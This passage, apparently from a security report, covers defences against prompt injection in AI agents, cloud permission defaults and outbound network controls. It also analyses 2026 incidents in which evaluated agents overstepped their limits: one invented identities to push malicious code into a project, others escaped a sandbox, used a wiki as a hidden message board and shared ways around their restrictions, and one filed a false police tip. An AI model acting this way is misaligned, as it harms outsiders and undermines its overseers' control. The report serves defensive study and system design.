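
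Researchers can test a defence independently of the model by assuming that the model is already compromised. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Some of these attacks fail even without a defence, because the agent hasn't yet gathered the data the call needs. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the core of an operating system enforces the permissions, and the agent holds a capability, much like Hardy's, for each function its task requires. The researchers ran 249 attack cases three times each with GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily fooled model. The model tried 2,095 calls to functions it had no capability for, and the system refused them all.

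Those refusals show that the enforcement worked, but they don't cover attacks through functions the task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* acknowledges that replaying recorded runs can't show how a real agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might find another way to carry out the attack or to finish the user's task.

### Tracking data into an outgoing call

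In Progent's Slack example, the rule fixes the recipient but permits any text in the message. Information-flow defences also track where each piece of data came from to decide whether a particular call may include it.

FIDES gives data a confidentiality label and an integrity label, and carries both through the agent's operations. The confidentiality label could keep Birch's balance out of mail to Acme, and the integrity label could prevent text in an invoice from determining the recipient. Shi and colleagues point out that someone has to label the data sources first. CaMeL derives the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so untrusted data can't change the sequence.

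CaMeL resists attacks well, but Betser and colleagues place it among the defences that complete the fewest tasks. They put the delay from CaMeL and a similar system at three to nine times the undefended agent's running time. They took the competing systems' results from those systems' papers, so different test conditions may explain some of the gap.

This approach has the most difficulty with tasks in which outside text legitimately determines the next action. For example, an agent told to "do what Alice's email says" can't plan everything before reading the email. *Trident* (2026) compared several defences on such tasks. FIDES did better than the paper's own design when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its lead came from 18 tasks in which content decides the actions. On those tasks, it asked for approval about twice per run.

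Trident's planning model receives references to stored results and short answers in a fixed format, not the full text that tools return. In the paper's own benchmark, no piece of an injected instruction longer than 46 characters reached the planner, while undefended agents typically received nearly all 428 characters of the instruction. No attack on that benchmark succeeded when a user reviewed the approval requests. When the measurement assumed automatic approval, the strongest attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, so the defence depends partly on the user's attention.

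### What simulated tools leave out

AgentDojo's bank is a collection of Python functions that change records in a simulated world. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* confines the agent with a real operating-system component but keeps AgentDojo's simulated tools. The 544-scenario benchmark also simulates its tools, and it scripts their errors. Shi and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by moving AgentDojo's tools onto MCP servers and connecting them to widely used agent software. About 1% of attacks succeeded with Progent in this setup, but the bank and inbox were still simulated.

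None of these benchmarks sends a request through a real cloud provider's policy check or a company's firewall. They can show that a defence blocks a call to a payment function, but they can't detect a role with an overly broad resource name, an organisation-wide policy that somebody forgot to attach, a script that uses the machine's credentials without calling a tool, or a firewall rule that permits a domain shared with strangers. An attack success rate of 1% on AgentDojo measures only the tool layer, so an administrator still has to test the role and the network.

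### A probe of Amazon's network modes

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, by Gebala, reports a test on 26 April 2026 of the three network modes for the AgentCore component that runs code for agents. Public mode gives the code internet access. Sandbox mode restricts it to a small part of AWS. VPC mode places it in the customer's own private network, which in this test had no route to the internet. Gebala ran similar scripts in each mode to look up names and open connections, then repeated the VPC test after adding AWS's DNS firewall.

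| Probe | Public | Sandbox | VPC | VPC with DNS firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an outside name | Answered | Failed | Answered | Failed |
| Connect to an outside site | Connected | Failed | Timed out | Failed |
| Connect to S3 | Not reported | Connected | Timed out | Timed out |
| Call AWS's identity service | Answered | Unreachable | Not reported | Not reported |

Earlier research had found that sandbox mode left lookups of outside names open, and AWS had closed them by the time of this test.

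VPC mode blocked connections to outside sites but still allowed DNS lookups of their names, which left DNS open as an outbound channel. After Gebala added the DNS firewall, those lookups failed, while lookups for AWS services still worked. The code and network were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that the firewall blocked the lookups.

The network modes did not remove the execution role. In public mode, a call to AWS succeeded under the role's identity. In sandbox mode, the local service that helps supply the role's credentials still responded. Gebala published no credential result for VPC mode, but AWS's guide warns that code inside the machine can obtain the role's credentials.

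This matters most in sandbox mode, where the code could also reach S3. If the role could write to a stranger's bucket, the network restriction would not prevent the transfer, but narrower S3 permissions would. Gebala did not attempt such a transfer, so the test showed that the connection was open but not that data could leave through it.

The test used one account in one region, and AWS can change the service at any time. It involved no model, task or attacker. It measured which paths were open to code on the machine, whereas AgentDojo measures how often a model can be led to misuse its tools. Estimating how often a deployed agent would leak data requires both measurements on the same system.

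## What surveys and studies of default settings show

Setup tools will create a role for an agent, so developers rarely have to write one from scratch. Researchers learn which settings companies use either by reading them in the companies' accounts or by asking staff. Reading the settings gives better evidence, since staff may not know what a role permits. However, the studies that do this mostly describe cloud accounts in general, and most figures about agents come from surveys that security vendors paid for.

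### The role a toolkit created

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore automatically creates an execution role for the agent, along with an environment, a memory store and a repository for its software. AWS's guide to the toolkit advertises the automatic roles as "Instant Setup". *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, finds that several of the role's permissions covered the whole AWS account.

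| Permission | What the default role covered | What one agent normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change stored conversations | Every agent's memory | Its own memory |
| Download packaged software | Every repository, including those of unrelated programs | Its own repository |
| Run code in an interpreter | Every interpreter | One interpreter, if any |
| Start an agent | Every agent | Usually none |

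The last two permissions give the agent access beyond its own role, because interpreters and other agents have their own roles. Permission to start a Lambda function can do the same. If the invoice agent had this default role, a hostile invoice could lead it to start a payroll agent that can read salaries.

A network filter would not have helped much, since all these requests go to AWS services that an agent may legitimately need. The remedy is a role that grants access only to the agent's own resources.

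Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are meant for development and testing. Unit 42 does not report any change to the roles themselves.

AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* now tells customers to write narrower policies for production. Its sample execution role has no permission to use memories, interpreters or other agents, but it lets an agent download software from every repository the account has in one region. Other lines in the same policy cover only resources with the agent's name. The sample also lets the agent obtain a token for a user by supplying an identifier, without proof that the user has signed in. The page advises production customers to deny that operation if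 their application has signed user tokens.

Convenient defaults tend to be broad because developers quickly notice a role that is too narrow. It causes an "access denied" error on the first day, and the developer complains or gives up. An overly broad role causes no error, so nothing prompts anyone to fix it. The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and repository itself, so in principle it could have named them in the role, but it could not have determined which other services the agent would need.

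*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems. He said organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Meanwhile, people come to depend on the agent, and removing a permission might break something.

Unit 42 studied the toolkit, not its users, so its work doesn't show how many production agents run under the default role. If a team kept that role and also accepted the public network mode, the default in AWS's configuration library, neither its permissions nor its network settings would restrict the agent much.

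### Other defaults that companies kept

Tenable, which sells cloud security software, reported in 2025 on companies that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, Google's service for writing and running AI code in notebooks. In 77% of them, at least one notebook used Google's default service account, which Tenable considers overprivileged. The figure covers notebooks rather than agents, but a developer could easily accept a default role for an agent in the same way.

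New Azure AI resources come with long-lived keys switched on, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of its customers using these resources had left that setting unchanged. Among organisations using Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, 17% had Bedrock's long-lived keys. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the Azure figure counts keys that are available and the Bedrock figure counts keys in use. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many companies keep the default settings.

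Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) comes closest to measuring agents' own roles. Tenable found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services could use, and that 70% of roles for Bedrock agents were inactive. According to Voice&Data, the data came from customer environments between April and October 2025, before many of today's agents existed. An inactive role is harmless until someone uses it, but it keeps its permissions, and a developer in a hurry may attach it to a new agent.

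### How many companies use perimeter policies

Perimeter policies, which limit access to trusted identities, resources and networks, are the only control with comparable figures for 2025 and 2026. The figures come from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software and can read its customers' policies directly. Its sample covers thousands of organisations, and it collected the latest data in September 2026. The percentages below are shares of the organisations that had at least one place on AWS to attach such a policy.

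| Where the policy applies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 40% | 55% |
| A single storage bucket | 33% | 47% |
| A private network endpoint | 13% | 19% |
| Principals across the organisation's accounts | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resources across the organisation's accounts | 0.1% | 0.4% |

An organisation can appear in several rows. Datadog counts it as a user if any of its policies contains at least one condition from a list, so a company that protects one of its three hundred buckets counts the same as one that protects them all. Datadog also added three newly released conditions to the list for 2026, which may account for a little of the increase.

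The most common kind of policy would do little to contain the invoice agent. A policy on the company's invoice bucket can keep strangers from reading it, but the agent is allowed to read it, and the policy has no effect when the agent uploads an invoice to somebody else's bucket. A policy on the network endpoint could block the upload if it checked who owned the destination bucket. However, most of the endpoint policies in the 2025 data checked which account the caller belonged to (Mooney, *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations*), and the agent would pass that check.

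The share of companies that restrict where their data can be copied is therefore probably well below 55%, and perhaps below 19%. Nearly all could add such restrictions through organisation-wide policies, since 96% already use AWS Organizations, the feature those policies depend on. Organisation-wide policies are harder to introduce than bucket policies because a mistake can disrupt every account at once instead of a single bucket.

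### Permissions that nobody uses

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cyera, found that 96% of the 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers went unused over 90 days. Oso sells software for managing permissions, and Cyera sells data security software.

Oso's 4% figure for overall permission use mostly reflects people who never open an application. Oso also reports that only 4% of workers took any action in most applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. If every worker held the same number of permissions, these two figures would put overall use at about 0.7% (0.04 × 0.17), so the overall figure may also depend on how permissions are spread among workers. The 17% is a better guide to how loosely a role fits someone who uses it.

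None of these workers is an agent, but Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) argues that an agent which inherits an employee's account also gets all the permissions the employee never used. A company can avoid this by giving its agent a separate role. Oso says the study is the first of its kind as far as it knows, so there is no 2025 edition to compare it with. The sample also leans towards careful companies, because those in it had already bought access-control tools.

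Oso's measure of permission use leaves out some of the excess access that matters most for leaks. It counts a worker who can read 1,000 documents and opens one as having fully used the permission to read. In a separate count of records, Oso found that workers opened 9% of those they could reach. Yet it advises companies to cut permissions to modify, delete and export first, and calls read-only access a lower priority. That order makes sense for limiting damage to records, but not for preventing leaks, where read access matters most.

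### Whose identity agents use

Evidence about agents' identities comes from surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran the survey. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

Of the companies surveyed, 36% said their agents usually act under a dedicated identity, which is what Microsoft recommends. An application or workload identity was named by 52%, a shared service account by 43% and a human user's identity by 31%. The answers overlap because companies use several arrangements at once. The percentages are shares of companies, not agents, so a company with one agent on a dedicated identity and fifty on a shared account would count under both.

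When asked how companies decide what an agent may access, only 18% of respondents said access depended on the agent's own permissions, and 23% said it followed the permissions of the person making the request. Using the requester's permissions helps protect against the confused-deputy problem, but it can still give the agent more access than its task needs.

Baron also found that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often get more access than necessary, though only 21% agreed strongly. Respondents were giving an opinion about agents in general, and nobody compared the agents' roles with their tasks, so the result does not mean that 74% of agents are overprivileged.

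Sponsors sometimes make such results sound firmer than they are. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of more than 285 IT and security professionals, 44% said they used or planned to use static API keys, which stay valid until someone replaces them, for their agents. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) gives 44% as the share that "rely on" such keys, which counts plans as current use. Strata sponsored the survey and sells identity management software. Only 21% of respondents kept a real-time inventory of their agents. The rest would have trouble answering detailed questions about what all their agents can do.

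### What companies say they restrict

Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report*. Most worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In the second quarter of 2026, 26% said their organisations restricted agents to authorised tasks and data, and the report concludes that the other 74% do not restrict theirs. But only 64% had AI in production. If both percentages are shares of all respondents, as Kiteworks says its figures normally are, up to 41% (26 ÷ 64) of the organisations with AI in production may have this control.

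Kiteworks also says the gap has widened, because its December 2025 forecast put the share without this control at 63%. That forecast was based on a different survey of 225 people, so the two numbers do not show a trend. The new report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of companies with a way to shut down a misbehaving agent, 30% in one place and 21% in another.

Respondents' limited knowledge also weakens this evidence. Kiteworks found that 49% could not name their own organisation's log management platform without asking a colleague. Kiteworks says its scores are more objective than self-assessment because they count specific controls, but the same people reported whether those controls existed.

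The wording of a question can also change the answer substantially. Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed they could see how AI systems accessed data and systems, but only 49% claimed they could see and audit every action an agent took. A quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any option. This share reflects priorities rather than adoption, since a company could define permissions carefully and still consider two other controls more important.

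About a quarter of the companies in that survey had seen an agent access data it should not have, and a similar share had seen one connect to a system without approval. In such cases, the company had usually already granted the permission or left the connection open, whether or not it meant to. The survey did not separate permission failures from network rule failures, so it is little help in deciding which to fix first.

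### What nobody has counted

There is no reliable figure for adoption of outbound allowlists for agents in 2025 or 2026. The closest survey questions cover other controls. Kiteworks counts data-loss rules, but these stop employees and systems from sending sensitive data to unapproved AI tools, whereas an allowlist limits where an agent can send data. Its survey also covers network isolation, which it describes as a way to cut off an agent's access to data. A company could isolate an agent in an emergency but otherwise let it contact any website.

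Surveys of permissions may not show whether agents can send information out. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals for the network security company Netskope, 40% reported agents with write access to email. That access may mean filing messages, drafting them or sending them to strangers, and only sending passes information out.

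The share of agents under both kinds of control is also unknown, and separate surveys cannot supply it. If a share *p* of companies limits permissions and a share *q* limits outbound traffic, the share that does both can be anywhere between these bounds:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ both ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Kiteworks reports that 27% of companies have data-loss rules and 26% have task restrictions. If data-loss rules are generously counted as outbound control, the share of companies with both kinds of control could be anywhere from zero to 26%. Careful companies probably adopt controls together, which would put the true figure towards the upper end, but that is a guess. Even an exact figure would not show how many agents have both, since a company may apply both to its invoice agent and neither to a developer's coding assistant.

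Somebody would have to read both the role and the network rules of each agent in a large sample. Cloud providers are best placed to do this, because they hold both settings for the agents they host. Oso similarly says that analyses from large infrastructure providers would add considerably to what is known about permissions. Such analyses would still miss agents that run on developers' laptops.

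## What incidents with tested and deployed agents show

Several organisations published reports in 2026 describing what some agents did when a control was missing. Most of the incidents happened during tests, and in most of them the agent could reach outside systems because its operators had left a connection open. Nobody knows how many agents work under both least-privilege permissions and outbound controls.

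### An isolated machine with an open connection

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It gave each agent a simulated network containing a protected piece of data and told the agent to find the data. The agents ran in virtual machines that isolated them from the institute's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. The institute also gave the machines open internet access so that the agents could download tools.

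The test covered seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents to cooperate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions as part of one long effort.

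In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

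AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice" but that purpose-built monitoring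 should have been running from the start.

AISI's own IAM policies could have done little, because the agents acted through accounts on outside services, including some they had created. A policy on an AISI role has no effect on a GitHub account. GitHub's own permissions did help, since anyone can propose a change to a public project but only someone with write access can accept it. The agent lacked that access, so it tried to persuade a person who had it.

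An outbound control could have stopped much more. If the agents needed tools from only a few known sites, an allowlist would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service the agent used to contact people. Many security tools are published on GitHub, but allowing the whole domain would also have let the malicious proposal through. The institute could have downloaded the tools beforehand, or used a proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub but blocked uploads and new accounts.

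AISI has promised to extend fine-grained network controls to its simulated networks. It says it already used these controls in all its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify each grant of internet access, and new monitoring will be able to block actions during a run. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Whether the new controls would have stopped the GitHub proposal depends on how they treat GitHub, which agents need for downloads.

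In its August report, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it called its evidence mixed. The answer matters a great deal for judging the models but less for choosing a network rule, which blocks the connection whatever the agent believes.

### Connections that nobody meant to leave open

AISI had chosen to give its agents internet access, but in Anthropic's tests the access was accidental. On 30 July, five days before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

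A later search found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done the same in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to evaluations built by the same partner. In each case, the prompt wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access.

The prompt may have made the problem worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that a model told it has no internet access may be less likely to treat the systems it finds as real. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the network.

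Better wording alone would not have prevented the offensive actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still took them when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Because the exercises were meant to run offline, a network rule could have blocked every outside connection except the one to the model without disrupting the tests.

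The systems Claude entered belonged to other organisations, so neither Anthropic's IAM policies nor its partner's applied to them. The owners' access controls failed to keep Claude out. Stronger ones might have worked, but a company running an agent can't fix the permissions of every system the agent might reach.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The environment should connect only to the model's interface, the keys for that interface should stay outside the environment, and someone should verify this setup before every evaluation. Verification addresses the July incidents most directly, because those tests were already supposed to be offline.

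Anthropic had also been tightening security on its own infrastructure since April. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Agents can also escape a closed network. In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. They attacked the AI company Hugging Face and eventually compromised accounts on four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026). Once an agent is past the network boundary, it is limited only by the permissions on whatever it can reach and the credentials it can find there.

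### Read-only agents that wrote to a wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The site had been almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the messages in late August and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's history.

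The researchers' published data set contains 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, under 3,103 agent names, though they put the number of posts they reconstructed at around 18,000. About 13,000 of the edits came in one week in June.

The researchers believe that the agents were working on timed research tasks, for which OpenAI meant them to have read-only access to the web. The restriction filtered requests by type, but the website's code determined what each request did. Limiting agents to "safe" web methods therefore doesn't guarantee read-only access, and in this case it left thousands of agents with a way to publish.

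The agents used it mainly to help one another with the tasks. According to TechSpot, some agents received questions that others had already answered, so they could reply almost at once without doing the research. Agents also exchanged advice on getting around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting the pages, one agent made a backup that it expected to survive longer.

The separate runs were therefore no longer independent, much as in AISI's test. In Lampson's terms, the wiki was a storage channel. An evaluator who wants to measure what a single agent can do has to close such channels, even if the agents hold no secrets and do no damage.

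No IAM policy at OpenAI governed the wiki, though the site's owner could have required an account. OpenAI could have cut the agents' connection to the live site by serving them stored copies of web pages, or it could have made its fetch tool refuse URLs that a model had composed. An ordinary allowlist would have suited these agents poorly because their job was to search the open web.

A proxy that logged the number of requests to each destination might have exposed the problem sooner, without anyone reading a message. Thirteen thousand edits in a week is about 1,900 a day, all to one obscure site. Agents that spread their posts over many sites would be harder to notice.

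OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. In a statement the next day, reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said its agents "wrote to several internet sites". It said it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed. It acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand and promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

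According to Fortune (2026), Reuters also cited unnamed OpenAI employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its statement, it did not say when it had learned of the posts, how it had tried to keep the agents from writing, or which other sites they had written to. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI knowingly chose a weak restriction or believed it was strong.

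### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an account of less serious behaviour by Claude. It sorts the cases into four categories, and different controls would have mattered in each category. Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies.

| What Claude did | Permissions that applied | Outbound control that could have helped |
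|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | The server owner's, which the flaw undermined | An allowlist of sites |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | None, if the form was open to the public | A block on submitting forms, or a person's approval |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | The website owner's | An allowlist of sites |
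| Used outside link services to get around limits in its fetch tool | None | A check on the final destination |

In the best-known case involving a form, Claude gave a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote on a tip form, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the city's police about the tip on 7 October.

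A police force wants tips from people it doesn't know, so it can't sensibly require every sender to have an account and a role. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to apply the control. A fetch tool that only retrieves pages normally couldn't submit such a form, though the wiki case is a reason not to rely on that alone. An agent that has to test forms could use a copy of the site that sends nothing to the real one.

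The case also shows that one action can be both a write and a send. The tip added a record to the police's system, but from Anthropic's side it was a message to an outsider, and a review of Claude's write permissions on Anthropic's own resources would not have found it.

Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut applies to all internal evaluations until the company can ensure control of its agents. In August, only cyber evaluations had no internet access by default. A total cut is crude and makes web research harder to test realistically, but it would stop actions in all four categories without anyone having to predict the next one. It would not affect the agents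 that Anthropic's staff use in their daily work, which accounted for some of the behaviour in the report.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether a narrower control, such as blocking form submissions, would have been enough.

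### Deleted branches

An agent can do damage without contacting anyone new. In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lists an example from its internal log of agent mistakes, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted some remote code branches. A remote branch is a separate line of work within a shared project, stored on the server from which colleagues fetch it.

Nearly any outbound rule that let this agent do its job would also have let it delete the branches. A coding agent has to reach the code server, so the server would be on any allowlist. Even a proxy that decrypts traffic and checks each request's method and path might miss the deletion, because Git can use the same method and path to create a branch as to delete one. To catch the deletion, the proxy would have to read the Git command inside the request.

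Permissions can prevent this. Code-hosting services let administrators restrict who may delete which branches. If the agent could create and update its own branches but not delete anyone else's, and it misread the same instruction, the deletion would fail with an error message. The restriction would rarely interfere with the agent's work, since writing code rarely requires deleting a colleague's work.

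This limit has to be set in the code host's permission system. A narrow cloud role would not impose it, just as an AWS policy could not restrict what the invoice agent's chat token can do.

In its brief account, Anthropic does not specify which permissions the agent held or why. An administrator may have deliberately given it permission to delete, or the agent may have been using a developer's login, as coding assistants often do. In the second case, the agent would need its own identity before anyone could remove the permission from the agent alone.

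Deletions are often easier to reverse than messages. A colleague with a recent copy of the branch can upload it again, and a company with backups can restore a table. If an agent sends one supplier another supplier's balance, the company can't undo the disclosure.

### How far the cases generalise

Anthropic has come closest to counting such incidents. After finding the fourth intrusion, it searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

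Four in 481 million doesn't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave when it can. The initial scan set aside about 98% of the transcripts, so most of these agents probably had no open connection to misuse. The search also looked for severe cases and would not have counted something like the Philadelphia tip. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set from agents with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

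By contrast, AISI's figure of 9 runs in 43 is biased upward as an estimate for ordinary use, because its agents had an offensive task, an open connection and no cyber classifiers. A company whose agent reconciles invoices should expect a far lower rate. Anthropic likewise believes that the behaviour in its four intrusions is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases show that smaller oversteps also occur in less hostile work, but Anthropic gives no rate for them.

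Selective publication also skews the record. Nearly all of these accounts come from AI developers and a government institute, which keep detailed transcripts and have reasons to publish. An ordinary company may have neither the transcripts nor a reason to publish. The wiki posts became known because outsiders found them on a publicly readable site, months after the agents started writing there.

Destructive writes are probably under-reported compared with outbound failures. When an agent messages a stranger, at least one person outside the company sees it and may complain or call a journalist. If the agent deletes an internal table, the company can restore it from a backup and tell nobody. Outbound failures therefore may not be more common than permission failures, even though they dominate the published cases of 2026.

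## How the two layers are combined in practice

Permissions and outbound controls overlap at the cloud provider's own services, where a single request can both write to a resource and send data out. Cloud providers designed perimeter policies for such requests.

### Two buckets behind one domain

A domain allowlist can't distinguish the company's S3 bucket from a stranger's, because software can reach both through the same regional domain. The bucket's name is then in the URL path, which encryption hides from an ordinary filter.

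A proxy that decrypts traffic could read the bucket's name, but the name doesn't identify the owner. AWS warns that if a business partner deletes a bucket, somebody else could create one with the same name in an account the company doesn't trust.

AWS can check ownership directly because it records which account owns each bucket. When it evaluates a request, it fills in a context key called `aws:ResourceOrgID` with the identifier of the organisation that owns the target. (An organisation here is the set of AWS accounts that one company manages together.) Another key, `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, identifies the caller's organisation. An administrator can attach the following policy, adapted from an AWS sample, to the private endpoint that connects the agent's network to S3:

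```json
{
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OurCallersOurBuckets",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-buyerexample",
          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-buyerexample"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy lets a request through only if the caller and the bucket both belong to the company. It blocks an upload to the stranger's bucket but not one to the company's bucket, although both go to the same domain. The policy grants no permissions itself, so the agent's role still has to allow the action.

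### Three places to enforce a perimeter

An endpoint policy does nothing about requests that take another route. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* therefore combines it with two kinds of organisation-wide policy.

| Policy | Requests it covers | Requests it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Service control policy | Those by the company's own users and roles, from any network | Those made with an outsider's credentials |
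| Resource control policy | Those for the company's own resources, from any caller | Those for other people's resources |
| Endpoint policy | Those that pass through the endpoint, from any caller | Those that take another route |

A service control policy can block the invoice agent's role from uploading to the stranger's bucket, even if the bucket accepts uploads from that role and the request comes from a network the company doesn't run. If the agent uses credentials that an outsider supplied, the service control policy doesn't apply, because the caller is no longer one of the company's principals, but the endpoint policy still blocks the upload. A resource control policy keeps strangers out of the invoice bucket, even if a developer has accidentally made it public.

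A perimeter needs exceptions because some legitimate access crosses it. For example, AWS services deliver logs to a customer's bucket using their own identities, which don't belong to any customer's organisation. AgentCore loads an agent's software from a bucket that AWS owns. A business partner may also expect uploads to its own account. AWS recommends that an exception for a partner specify both the bucket's name and the partner's account number, so that the exception stops working if someone else acquires the bucket name.

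A broad exception can remove much of the perimeter's protection. Athena, AWS's service for querying stored files, acts with the customer's credentials and can write its results to a bucket the customer doesn't own. Exempting every request that an AWS service makes on a customer's behalf would exempt those writes too. AWS suggests exempting named services instead.

AWS also lists cases that the ownership check doesn't cover. Some resources belong to the company but send data elsewhere, such as a rule that forwards events to another account or a shared disk snapshot. The check passes because the company owns the rule or the snapshot. AWS's main remedy is to deny the sharing actions to everyone except a few privileged roles. In these cases a limit on writes does prevent a leak, because opening the channel requires changing a setting.

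Another gap is that a private endpoint serves a single AWS region, so requests to buckets in other regions don't pass through it and its policy doesn't apply to them. The company needs endpoints for the other regions or a proxy that blocks requests to them. Databases inside the customer's own network are also outside the perimeter if they use their own logins instead of IAM. They depend on firewall rules and the database's own permissions.

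### Google's perimeter

Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls. (VPC stands for virtual private cloud, a customer's private network on a provider's machines.) The administrator chooses which projects and Google services to put inside a perimeter. Data moves freely within it, but by default, copying between two buckets fails if one is outside. Google Cloud describes this check as independent of IAM. If misconfigured permissions expose a bucket, the perimeter still refuses requests from unauthorised networks.

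Administrators can start with a dry run, which records the requests the perimeter would have blocked without blocking them. The perimeter doesn't support every Google Cloud service. Some metadata, such as bucket names, can also get past its checks, so Google tells customers to protect metadata with IAM.

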